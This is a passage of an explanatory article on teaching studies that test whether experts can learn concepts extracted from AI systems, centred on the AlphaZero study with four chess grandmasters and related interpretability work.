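# Testing whether experts can learn a concept extracted from an AI system: pre-test, instruction and post-test studies

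## What a teaching study tests

Interpretability research studies what a trained neural network has learned by examining its internal workings as well as its answers. Researchers sometimes pick out a pattern inside the network and propose that it represents a concept, meaning a piece of knowledge such as an idea about piece placement in chess or a visual sign of disease in a scan. If the network outperforms the best human experts, the pattern may represent something no person knows yet. To check, experimenters can run a teaching study, in which they measure how well experts do a task, teach them the concept, and measure them again on new cases. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this kind with four chess grandmasters, using concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned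 chess only by playing against itself.

A rise in the experts' scores supports some claims about the concept more strongly than others, and people who say that a network "has" a concept are often making several claims at once.

### Activations, concept vectors and prototypes

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, called its activations for that input. One late layer of AlphaZero outputs 16,384 activations for every chess position, none of them labeled. Saying that the network has a concept means that some pattern in these activations tracks something meaningful about the position.

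A simple example is the bishop pair, which a player has when both the light-squared and the dark-squared bishop are still on the board. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for this and many other human chess ideas in AlphaZero, which was trained without human games. They labelled thousands of positions by whether they had the feature, then fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations with weights chosen so that the sum is high when the feature is present and low when it is absent. These weights form the concept vector, which has one entry per activation and so defines a direction in the space of possible activations.

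In a simplified layer with three activations, weights of (1, 0, 0.5) give a position with activations (2, 5, 3) a score of 2 + 0 + 1.5 = 3.5, and a position with activations (0, 4, 1) a score of 0.5. If positions with the bishop pair consistently score higher than positions without it, including positions not used to choose the weights, then the layer contains information about the bishop pair that a weighted sum can extract.

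A prototype is a case that strongly exemplifies the concept according to its vector. In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) scored every position in a data set and kept the top 2.5% for concepts visible in a single position. For concepts that motivate a plan, they compared lines of play and kept a position if, at every step, the line AlphaZero preferred scored at least as high as a weaker line from its search.

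People already had the concept of the bishop pair when they looked for its vector. A machine-extracted concept starts as a pattern that researchers find in a trained network's internal activity and propose as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task. They find the vector first, then the prototypes, and may never find a name for the concept. Schut and colleagues define a unit of knowledge as information that is useful for solving a task and contains nothing irrelevant. Their example is the concept of a beak, which a person has grasped once they can pick out beaks on birds they haven't seen. Teaching is central to their argument because they test a concept by whether it can be passed to another agent and help that agent with a task.

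### Five claims that come bundled together

The sentence "this network contains a new concept that experts can learn" makes at least five claims:

1. The concept vector is not an artefact of the method that produced it.
2. The network uses the concept in arriving at its output.
3. The concept helps with the task.
4. People do not already know it.
5. People can learn it.

Each needs its own evidence, and the first is harder to establish than it seems because extraction methods tend to return something whatever one gives them. The clearest warnings come from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built versions in which they held the directions, or the patterns of when each one switches on, at or near random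 values. These versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a separate test on artificial data where the true features were known, three of four designs recovered only 7–9% of them while still reconstructing the data fairly well. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from untrained language models with random weights can look about as interpretable as features from trained models. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) shows that the dictionary depends on the random seed.

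This doesn't refute the AlphaZero vectors, because they came from a different method, but it does show that a concept looking sensible to a reader is weak evidence for it. Controls like those of McGrath and colleagues provide better evidence. They also ran their probes on the raw board, on an untrained copy of the network and on random labels. If a probe can read a concept equally well from the raw board, finding it in the network doesn't show that the network learned it.

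A probe can show that a network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues say that concept methods of this kind capture correlation. To test for causation, a researcher has to change the activations along the concept vector and see whether the output changes accordingly. Schut and colleagues report that amplifying a concept vector inside AlphaZero made its moves match the concept more closely. This is the right sort of test, but it also needs a baseline, because in the sparse autoencoder experiments, partly random versions scored 0.73 on a benchmark of targeted edits to a model, and trained ones scored 0.72.

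A network might also use a pattern that doesn't help, or that helps only in combination with the network's enormous search. To test whether a concept was useful, Schut and colleagues trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on the concept's prototypes and tested it on prototypes it had not seen. It improved more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

Novelty attracts the most excitement of any claim about these concepts and is probably the hardest to establish. The AlphaZero team tested whether a concept vector is easier to rebuild from the network's activations on AlphaZero's own games than from its activations on human games. This test compares records of play, so it doesn't show whether human players know the concept. A grandmaster may know an idea but rarely get the chance to use it, or may consider it wrong for the positions where AlphaZero uses it. The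 researchers suspect that much of the difference lies in which ideas players consider relevant to which positions. If so, a "new concept" may often be a familiar idea applied in an unfamiliar position, which would still be worth teaching.

### What the design can show, and its vocabulary

The pre-test and post-test measure a participant's performance before and after instruction, using different cases. Instruction is everything participants see or hear between the two tests in order to learn the concept, whether a written explanation or only solved examples. The answer key is the set of answers that count as correct, usually the machine's own choices. Because the two tests use different cases, one could be easier than the other. To guard against this, researchers can use matched forms, which are two sets of test cases of equal difficulty, so that either can serve as the pre-test or the post-test.

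A study with these parts directly tests whether people can learn something from the material. It gives weak evidence of novelty, since a low pre-test score shows that these participants did not find the machine's answers unprompted. It gives evidence of usefulness only as far as the answer key can be justified without relying on the machine's judgement. It gives almost no evidence on the remaining two claims, about artefacts and about what the network uses. A spurious vector's prototypes could still make excellent lessons, because each comes with analysis from a player stronger than any human, and experts would improve by learning from that analysis.

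This is also why a rise in scores does not show that people learned *this* concept. They may have got used to the format, picked up a general feel for how the machine plays, or realised that the obvious move is usually wrong in this experiment and started looking for strange ones. Schut and colleagues concede that such priming may account for part of their grandmasters' gain, but argue that players at that level look for non-obvious moves anyway. When they trained an AI student on a concept's prototypes, its play also improved on randomly chosen positions, so the effect of the training extended well beyond the concept.

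Several additions to the basic design help to separate these explanations. A foil is a test case that resembles a prototype but in which applying the concept gives the wrong answer. Someone who has merely acquired a taste for odd moves will fall for foils, and someone who knows when the idea applies should not. A comparison condition is whatever the experimenters give to participants, or do for a second concept, to show how much scores rise without the instruction under test. It might be an untaught concept, meaning a second concept on which the same participant sits both tests without any teaching. Or it might be a placebo explanation, which sounds relevant but carries no usable information. The quantity of interest is then the net gain:

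net gain = (improvement on the taught concept) − (improvement in the comparison condition)

Suppose a player goes from 3 correct answers out of 12 to 7 on the taught concept, and from 3 to 5 on an untaught one. The raw improvement on the taught concept is 4, but the player would have gained 2 of those without being taught it, so the net gain is 2.

### Michie's criterion

The idea of judging a machine learner by how well it teaches people predates modern interpretability. In 1988 Donald Michie proposed three grades of machine learner, which *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) defines. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner also states its hypotheses in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner must also teach the hypothesis to a human, whose performance then rises "to a level beyond that produced by the human studying the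 training data alone".

People must improve by more than they would have by studying the same data without a teacher. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this as a comparison between two random groups from the same population. One group briefly studies the examples and the other briefly studies the machine's output, and both then answer new cases without seeing the study material. The effect of the machine's explanation is the second group's mean score minus the first's. A positive difference, backed by a suitable statistical test, is a necessary condition for calling the machine ultra-strong.

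Muggleton and colleagues ran the first experiment on the criterion, with 43 cognitive science students. The task involved made-up chemical reactions, and the hidden rule had the same logical structure as "grandparent". Of the 22 students who first tried to work out the rule from examples, one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, then 5.24 after seeing the rules that a machine learning program had found. A second group of 21 students did an unrelated task before seeing the rules, and they averaged 4.33. This group makes the result convincing because its members had no earlier attempt to practise on and still did far better than people working from examples alone. However, the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can learn a new concept this way, because the students already understood the grandparent relation and had only failed to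 recognise it in the chemistry task.

Machine teaching can also fail to help learners, or even harm their learning. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) found that machine-learned rules helped learners of simple two-player games when the rules' complexity was within certain limits, but otherwise left them significantly worse off than unaided study. In the 2025 trial, Ai and colleagues taught people how to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault in a circuit. Explanations written with the help of language models gave no advantage over self-study, although language models acting as judges had rated them above hand-written templates. Researchers therefore still need to test whether people learn from highly rated explanations.

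A teaching study for a concept vector fits Michie's scheme awkwardly. A vector is not a symbolic hypothesis, and if the instruction consists of prototypes with the machine's solutions, the pupils are still studying data, selected using the vector. The fair equivalent of "the training data alone" would be an equal number of machine-solved cases selected without the vector. A study that only compares pre-test with post-test lacks this control, so it doesn't meet the criterion however much scores rise.

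### Other ways of testing a concept on people

The simplest alternative is to show people what a feature responds to and ask them to name it. This favours concepts that already have names, so it is poorly suited to new ones, and people can sometimes use a concept they misname. In an earlier experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, 46 of 78 students gave the wrong name to a rule that meant "grandfather", yet those students averaged 5.15 out of 7 on questions about it, against 6.68 for the students who named it correctly. In an odd-one-out test, people see several cases that share a feature and one that does not, and try to pick out the exception. Success shows that people can see what the other cases have in common. But Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, warn that the concepts people find sensible are not necessarily the ones a model uses. They tested their own method for image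 classifiers by prediction instead. Participants studied images along with the model's outputs and explanations, then tried to predict its outputs on new images, and the method helped significantly in two of three scenarios. Participants do well on this kind of test if they know how the model behaves, including the mistakes it makes. Finally, experimenters can measure people's performance while they have the machine's help, which is the right test for a tool but does not show what users retain without it. Teaching studies differ from all of these because they test unaided performance on new cases. They can still resemble prediction tests when the machine's own choices are the answer key, because a participant who has learned to guess what the machine would do scores just as well as one who understands why.

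### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and professionals soon began training with similar programs. Their later games might therefore seem to test whether experts can learn from an AI system.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (October 2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues analysed roughly 1,800 professional tournament games from 1980 to 2026, in four-year bins of about 150 games each. They measured "strategic tension", meaning how far the fate of each group of stones and each disputed area depends on the others. They used KataGo, a strong Go program, to estimate how an extra stone shifts control across the board, built a network of the resulting dependencies, and took the largest eigenvalue of its weight matrix as the measure. Summed over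 the first 200 moves, tension rises across the period (R² = 0.643, p = 0.002). Professionals since 2016 leave more of the board unresolved than their predecessors did, and come closer to the level of tension of the Go program Leela Zero.

The timing only partly fits the paper's title. Tension was roughly flat until 2007 and began to climb around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. It peaked in 2016–2019, then settled at a higher level than before. The researchers connect the early rise with the first programs to use a new search technique, such as Crazy Stone. That is possible, but those programs were still well below professional strength, and some other change already under way in professional Go seems at least as likely.

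Tension is also a measure of style. It falls as rank improves among amateurs and strong players, so ordinary improvement doesn't easily explain its rise among professionals. For the same reason, the rise can't show that professionals got better. As evidence of improvement, Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier studies that link exposure to AI in board games with higher move quality and more novel play. Given all this evidence, it is reasonable to believe that Go professionals changed how they play, that they improved, and that AI contributed a good deal to both.

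The record doesn't show that any particular concept deserves the credit, though there are candidates. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview with David Silver, who was with the DeepMind team in Seoul for the match. Silver describes AlphaGo's Move 37, a type of move that players learn to make only on the third or fourth line from the edge and that AlphaGo made on the fifth, and says it has become part of Go knowledge. He also says that professionals now study the corner sequences of the later program AlphaGo Zero, which have become the norm in top competitions. This is testimony from one of the program's makers, but it is quite believable as an account of which moves spread. Over the same years, however, professionals also saw thousands of machine moves, got instant evaluations of their own games, and faced opponents who were studying the same material.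 Nobody tested them on one idea before they encountered it, or withheld a second idea for comparison. To find out whether a player who copies a corner sequence has also learned the reason for it, someone would have to show them a position where the sequence looks right but is wrong.

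## The AlphaZero study with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues released their study as a preprint in October 2023, and PNAS published a revised version in March 2025. They searched AlphaZero for concept vectors, discarded nearly all of them, used the rest to make chess puzzles, and gave the puzzles to four of the strongest players in the world. Most people who cite the study cite the players' scores, which are evidence about a concept only if the puzzles for that concept have something in common. Whether they do depends on how the team found the vectors.

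### From a line of play to a vector

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who is winning. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, mostly the promising ones. It records how often it visits each branch and the estimated value of the resulting positions. The search therefore produces one preferred line of play and many inferior ones, all from the same starting position.

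Schut and colleagues built their method on the contrast between these lines. AlphaZero may prefer a line because it increases something, such as the activity of White's pieces, or because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece. The preference can also be close to arbitrary, when both lines lead to equally good positions, so the researchers ignored pairs of lines with similar evaluations and visit counts. For the other pairs, they looked for a direction in activation space along which the preferred line scores at least as high as the inferior one at every step:

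minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t up to T

Here v is the concept vector, z⁺ₜ is the list of activations in one layer after t steps of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the same for the inferior line, and T is the number of steps. The dot means the weighted sum from the bishop-pair example. The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of v's entries, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small pushes most entries to exactly zero, so the vector depends on only a few activations. The team did this to meet their requirement that a unit of knowledge contain nothing irrelevant. They reversed the inequality for concepts that the plan prevents.

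For example, a layer might have three activations and each line two steps. The preferred line has activations (2, 1, 3) and then (3, 0, 4), while the inferior line has (2, 4, 1) and then (1, 2, 4). The vector (1, 0, 1) satisfies the constraints because it gives the preferred line scores of 5 and 7 and the inferior line scores of 3 and 5. Its norm is 2. The vector (0, −1, 0) also satisfies them, with scores of −1 and 0 for the preferred line and −4 and −2 for the inferior line. Its norm is 1, so the method would select it over the first vector. However, the first vector describes the plan as raising the first and third activations, while the second describes it as keeping the middle one low.

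Taken literally, the formula has a trivial solution, a vector of zeros, which gives every position a score of zero and satisfies every constraint with the smallest possible norm. Anyone rerunning the method would need to rule this out, for example by requiring a minimum gap between the two scores.

Many solutions can fit a single pair of lines by accident, so the researchers added more pairs. They compared the preferred line with inferior lines that branch off at the first move, the second move and so on, stopping five steps before the end so that each comparison had some depth. If a concept mattered only to the side making the plan, they applied the constraints at every second step. They hoped that more comparisons would reduce noise and make a vector less likely to mix several unrelated ideas.

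Even so, a ten-step line treated in this way gives at most about 60 comparisons to constrain the vector, while the layer the team relied on most has 16,384 activations. With so many more unknowns than constraints, some vector will nearly always fit, even if no idea lies behind the plan. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their vectors represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position. Almost all the evidence that a vector means something therefore has to come from the team's next steps.

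### Where they looked

The team chose layers by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They ran 17,184 positions from each set through the network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. In layer 23, which feeds the choice of move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. Two layers in between showed almost no difference. The raw board inputs had ranks of 728 and 730, so the differences in layers 19 and 23 did not come from a wider range of positions in AlphaZero's games.

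Schut and colleagues treat rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts. This is generous, because a direction of variation need not correspond to anything a player would call an idea. Differences of about 5% and 3% are reason enough to search those two layers first, but they are weak evidence for the paper's larger claim that AlphaZero has knowledge people lack.

The researchers also chose positions likely to involve advanced ideas. From AlphaZero's games, they kept positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. The disagreements probably reflect something AlphaZero learned late in training, well after it had passed human strength.

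### Two filters

The first filter was the test with an AI student described earlier. For each vector, the team split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. The student was a checkpoint, an earlier saved version of AlphaZero. It needed general chess skill but not the concept, so the team chose the latest checkpoint whose top move matched that of the final AlphaZero, the teacher, on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to bring its move probabilities closer to the teacher's, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They then counted how often the student and teacher chose the same top move in the test set.

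A weak student will improve after almost any lessons from a much stronger teacher, so the team also trained copies of the student on random positions. They took these positions from AlphaZero's games rather than human games because AlphaZero plays better and the positions are closer to those it trained on. After 50 passes through a small set of concept prototypes, a student performed as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

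This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the 20% rule, so most of the removed vectors were probably ones whose prototypes an earlier AlphaZero could already play well.

The second filter was the novelty test, also described earlier. The team took the main directions of variation in the activations from human games and in those from AlphaZero's games, used the first k of each to approximate the vector, and subtracted one error from the other:

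novelty score = (error using k human directions) − (error using k AlphaZero directions)

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games provide the better building blocks. The two sets of games differ in rank, so using every available direction would favour the larger set. The researchers used the same number of directions, k, for both sets, tried many values of k, and kept a concept only if its score was positive for all of them. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

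Out of every 1,000 vectors, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both. The novelty filter looks lenient, because any positive score was enough, however small. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which may give AlphaZero's directions an advantage unrelated to what people know. The teachability filter is stricter and includes a proper control, so it gives better evidence that a typical concept that passed both filters is more than an accident of the fitting.

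### What the grandmasters did

The preprint names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All hold or have held a world championship title, and Schut and colleagues place them in the top 0.004% of ranked players. The PNAS version omits the names, and the published scores are not linked to named players. Kramnik had already co-written several papers on AlphaZero with members of the same team, including the 2022 study of human concepts in its network, so at least one participant knew AlphaZero's play unusually well before the study began.

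Each puzzle was a prototype of one concept, and its solution was AlphaZero's move. In one prototype that Schut and colleagues print, White has an attack with its queen and rooks against Black's exposed king on the square f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 (Qc1) and starts to move its pieces to the other side of the board. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to regroup, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

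The players worked at home, in three phases:

1. For two hours, they solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. For one hour, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, which consisted of the main line and some relevant variations.
3. For two hours, they solved four new puzzles for each concept.

The researchers gave each player different concepts because they could not tell in advance which ones people would be able to learn, and wanted to try as many as possible. They randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases. They never named the concepts or told the players which puzzles belonged together, so to learn a concept, a player had to work out from a mixed batch which puzzles shared an idea and what it was.

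Each player saw 24 to 32 different positions. The paper gives a figure of 36 to 48 puzzles because it also counts the puzzles shown again in the second phase. A player with three concepts had about ten minutes per puzzle in the tests and five minutes to study each solution. A player with four concepts had seven and a half minutes per puzzle and less than four per solution. Even for a world champion, that is very little time to absorb a plan that may run for more than ten moves.

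At each stage the players also wrote down their reasoning. Schut and colleagues marked a correct move as wrong if the player had chosen it for the wrong reason. This guards against lucky guesses, which matter a lot when each concept has only four test puzzles. But someone must also decide which reason is right, and the researchers admit that their descriptions of the concepts may not capture them fully.

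The grandmasters took the tests at home, where they could have used a chess engine to find strong moves in seconds. Their low scores in the first phase make it unlikely that any of them did.

Several parts of the method also help filter out poor puzzles. Ignoring lines with similar evaluations should leave fewer puzzles with two equally good answers. Requiring the vector to favour the preferred line at every step should remove positions where the concept appears only briefly. But a position can evidently meet all the mathematical conditions without being very instructive. The preprint includes one puzzle, with the rook move 65.Rd1 as its solution, that Schut and colleagues themselves call uninformative.

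### The scores

All four players did better in the last phase than in the first. The table gives the number of puzzles solved and the improvement, as Schut and colleagues report them.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6% |

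Altogether, the players, who are among the best in the world, found AlphaZero's moves in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying its solutions and in 24 of 51 (47%) afterward.

The last row contains a small inconsistency. Six out of 16 is 37.5% and seven out of 15 is 46.7%, an improvement of about nine percentage points rather than six. The preprint gives this player's scores as 38% and 44%, and seven out of 16 would be 44%. Perhaps the team dropped one puzzle from the count and did not update the percentage. The discrepancy does not change the overall result, but the counts are a better basis for reusing the data than the percentages.

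Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report that this gain is statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12, but the variation between concepts implies a larger standard error.

The gains were very uneven. The player who had solved no puzzles at first gained five, while the player with the best first score gained one. The player who gained five may have had the most to learn, or may have happened to get a hard first set, because four puzzles per concept are too few for random allocation to make two sets equally difficult. The totals fit both explanations, and each probably accounts for part of the difference.

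### A concept that one grandmaster learned

Schut and colleagues describe one concept in detail. The player who studied it solved none of the four puzzles in the first phase and two of the four in the last.

In one of the first puzzles, White is about to make its ninth move. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which brings out a bishop towards the centre, as textbooks recommend. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, which invites Black to chase the bishop away by moving a pawn to h6. The bishop then goes to e3. Both sides have used one extra move, so the position is the same as after 9.Be3 except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

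Strong players know the general idea of provoking a pawn move to weaken the opponent's position, but AlphaZero can exploit it in surprising ways.

After the bishop reaches e3, Black castles, which puts the king behind the weakened pawn. The players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes a pawn there. Black's other knight then jumps to g4, uncovering an attack on the queen by the bishop behind it. AlphaZero takes the knight (13.hxg4), where nearly everyone would move the queen. It lets Black's bishop capture the queen and then recaptures the bishop. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a knight or bishop three, White has given up nine points for a knight, a bishop and a pawn. White has no quick win in return and goes on developing pieces. But the capture on g4 has moved White's pawn off the h-file, where Black's king has a weakness. White is better, but would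 be losing if Black's pawn were still on h7.

The solution to the other printed puzzle is 21.Qd2, a quiet queen move that the grandmaster also missed. In AlphaZero's main line, White follows it with a rook move to h3 and, on move 26, pushes a pawn to b4, where Black can capture it with check. The push exposes White's king on b1, which players learn very early not to do. White then sacrifices another pawn and a knight. The earlier quiet moves now become useful, because the queen moves from d2 to b2 and the rook from h3 to a3 to attack Black's queen. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster understood several purposes of 21.Qd2, such as protecting a pawn and keeping a knight out of e4, but still called the b4 advance "not natural".

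The researchers describe the common idea as a quiet move that improves a piece and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice, but say it is not immediately clear what exactly makes the examples a single concept. The later test puzzles for this concept included 24.Bb3 and 22...Bc6. Both are bishop moves that capture nothing and give no check, which fits the description, but a large share of the moves in any grandmaster game would also fit it.

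To understand the concept better, Schut and colleagues fitted a graph that links its vector to vectors for ideas that already have names. The graph linked the concept to White's space advantage and to recapturing material. The link with space was positive in one direction and negative in the other. They explain the positive link by saying that the plan gains space, and the negative one by saying that space is easier to gain when White has little of it. Both explanations are sensible, but if either sign can be explained, the graph is a weak test of the description.

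### Knowledge or calculation?

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, objects to the 9.Bg5 example because players often recognize an idea in a position but reject the move after missing something later in the variations. The grandmaster may have known the idea of provoking h6 but not calculated as far as the queen sacrifice. If so, the puzzle reveals a difference in calculating power between AlphaZero and a person rather than a missing concept. The post also points out that provoking 9...h6 helps White for a more ordinary reason. After 9.Be3, Black can exchange knights, move the other knight to h5 and then advance the f-pawn, with a good position. That advance is weaker with the pawn on h6, so a player could find 9.Bg5 without considering the queen sacrifice.

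This is a good objection to the claim that the concept is new. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the player learned something, because an hour of study is unlikely to improve a world-class player's calculation but could well change which moves the player calculates. Nobody examines every legal move, and a player who has just seen a queen sacrifice lead to a slow positional advantage may spend another minute on the next one instead of dismissing it. It is harder to say whether this counts as learning a concept or as becoming more willing to look at strange moves.

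The players' written comments might show whether the grandmaster never thought of 9.Bg5 or considered it and rejected it. The same position with Black's pawn on h7 would also make an excellent foil. It looks almost identical, but the queen sacrifice loses, so a player who understood the idea should decline to play it.

### A concept that did not get across

The preprint also discusses a concept that a grandmaster failed to learn. The solution to one of the concept's puzzles is 33.g4, which advances a pawn on the kingside, the half of the board where the kings begin the game. The solution to a later puzzle is 18.a4, which advances a pawn on the other side of the board.

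Pawns never move backwards, so a pawn that advances permanently gives up control of the squares it used to guard. In exchange, it can gain space, drive away enemy pieces or open a file for a rook. Whether the advance is worth it depends on the rest of the position. A player who has studied 33.g4 can't reuse that move on the other side of the board at move 18, when there are usually more pieces left. Only the reason for the move could carry over, and the player has to infer it from AlphaZero's continuations.

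The concept with the bishop move had an advantage because a queen sacrifice is memorable and gives the player a rough idea of what to look for, whereas a pawn advance has dozens of possible purposes. It is therefore hard to know why teaching the pawn advance concept failed. The concept may be too subtle to pick up from four examples, the examples may have been poor, or the vector may not represent one idea at all, in which case there was nothing to learn. Schut and colleagues had selected every concept because an AI student could learn it from prototypes, yet scores failed to rise on five of the 13 when people studied them.

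### The researchers' own caveats

Schut and colleagues call the human study "preliminary" in one version of their abstract, and in the PNAS text they write that it should only be seen as a proof of concept. Their main reason is the small number of participants. The number was small because they chose to work with the very best players. They thought that only people at the limit of human chess knowledge could learn ideas beyond it. They recommend a larger study before anyone draws statistical conclusions.

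The researchers also list factors besides the concepts that may have affected the scores. Some puzzles were harder than others, and some concepts may be harder to teach. Players may have overthought their answers, which is plausible if they knew that the obvious move had often been wrong. Overthinking would have lowered scores in the last phase, whereas priming, the tendency to look for strange moves in general, would have raised them. The study had no comparison condition, so its results can't be used to estimate either effect.

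The researchers also had only a few hours with each player, and they think unlimited time might produce deeper understanding. They would like to let players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. This seems valuable, because a grandmaster who prefers 9.Be3 mainly wants to know what is wrong with it, and a printed line that begins with 9.Bg5 may not show that.

The method is also limited to concepts that a single sparse direction can represent. It searches for one concept behind each plan, although a chess plan often serves several purposes at once.

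Schut and colleagues published all the prototypes they used with the players. They did not release AlphaZero's code or games, which are proprietary, and they withheld the players' individual answers for privacy reasons. Other researchers can therefore check the solutions with a strong chess engine or give the same puzzles to new players, but they can't re-extract the vectors from the same network or re-mark the original players' answers. The nearest substitute is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design, but its network may have learned different concepts.

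### How later work has used the study

Later papers often describe the result more confidently than the researchers did. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which proposes inventing new words for machine concepts, reports that the team successfully taught the concepts to the grandmasters, and concludes that they were "alien, but learnable". *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites the study as demonstrating that knowledge can pass from AI systems to people. Both overstate the result, because scores on some of the concepts did not rise and it remains uncertain whether any of the concepts were alien to the players. The study does make it plausible that top experts can learn something from material selected in this way.

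Another problem is that Schut and colleagues analysed only standard chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) studies a different chess network, which reaches a rating of 2750 in the standard game but drops close to amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. That network evidently relies heavily on familiar patterns. AlphaZero is a different system and uses search, so its concepts may transfer to Chess960 much better. But if they didn't, players would be learning tips about typical positions rather than general principles, and puzzles from standard games could not show which they had learned.

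Other researchers extended the extraction method in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), which uses the same contrast between better and worse lines to train a sparse autoencoder, the dictionary-learning tool described earlier. The method splits the autoencoder's features into two groups. Training pushes one group to take the same values on both lines, so that it captures what they share. It discourages each feature in the other group from being active on both lines at once, so that this group captures how they differ. One advantage is that a single training run produces many candidate concepts, whereas the original method produces one per optimisation problem. Researchers would still need to filter the candidates in ways like those above and teach them to people.

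*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) is the most useful follow-up for judging the original vectors. Press and Golubev worked without access to a network's activations. For each of 100 positions, they used the chess engine Stockfish to generate continuations after the best move and after a weaker one. They then asked language models to write a short program expressing a rule that holds in the first group of positions but not in the second. To catch rules that work by accident, they added a third group of near misses, in which play begins with the best move but a later mistake loses the advantage. A rule's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

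When the models only proposed rules from a few examples, they scored between 3% and 17% on average. One rule, which checked only whether White had a queen on d1 and Black had one on a5, fitted the examples but failed on every near miss. The best method, which first builds a collection of rules by testing them on 200,000 positions, scored 30%. These rules are not concept vectors, so the scores do not carry over directly to the AlphaZero study. But Schut and colleagues also started from features that separate better lines from worse ones, and neither of their filters includes near misses. Adding near misses would take little extra work and would show which of the surviving vectors track the reason for a plan and which track something that tends to accompany it.

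Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players to choose between pairs of explanations. The players preferred those from the new method 60% of the time (95% confidence interval: 49% to 71%), and two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. Press and Golubev did not test the players on new positions afterwards, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the explanations they preferred would have made them better at chess.

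## Choosing and recruiting participants

To support a claim that a concept is new, a study needs participants who know the field about as well as anyone does, like the four grandmasters. A strong amateur may miss AlphaZero's move even if many chess books explain the idea behind it. The idea is much less likely to be in those books if a former world champion misses the move.

A study that tests only whether people can learn a concept can use less skilled participants, as long as they don't already know the concept and can follow the lesson. Such participants are easier to recruit in the numbers that comparison groups require, but in a chess study, club players might improve by learning something every grandmaster already knows. A study that tests whether a concept is useful at work should recruit people who do that work, whether or not they are the best at it.

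A team that wants to support more than one claim can run more than one study. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, did this for a related question, how people work with a model that displays the concepts behind its predictions. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology, both consultants and trainees, each judged ten photographs of skin conditions. Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a similar model. The researchers had enough Blackjack players to compare eight combinations of model and explanation, including a model deliberately made less accurate. They compared only two combinations with the doctors, and 12 people were few even for that. One group of doctors adjusted the model's concepts 82 times and the other 11 times, but a few keen individuals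 could have produced that difference.

We can't learn much about dermatologists from studying blackjack players, though. Giving experts and non-experts the same lesson and test is better when the task allows it.

### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

Ophthalmologists photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They don't learn to tell a patient's sex from the photograph, but neural networks can do this well. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) set out to discover which features of the photographs such a network used and teach them to people.

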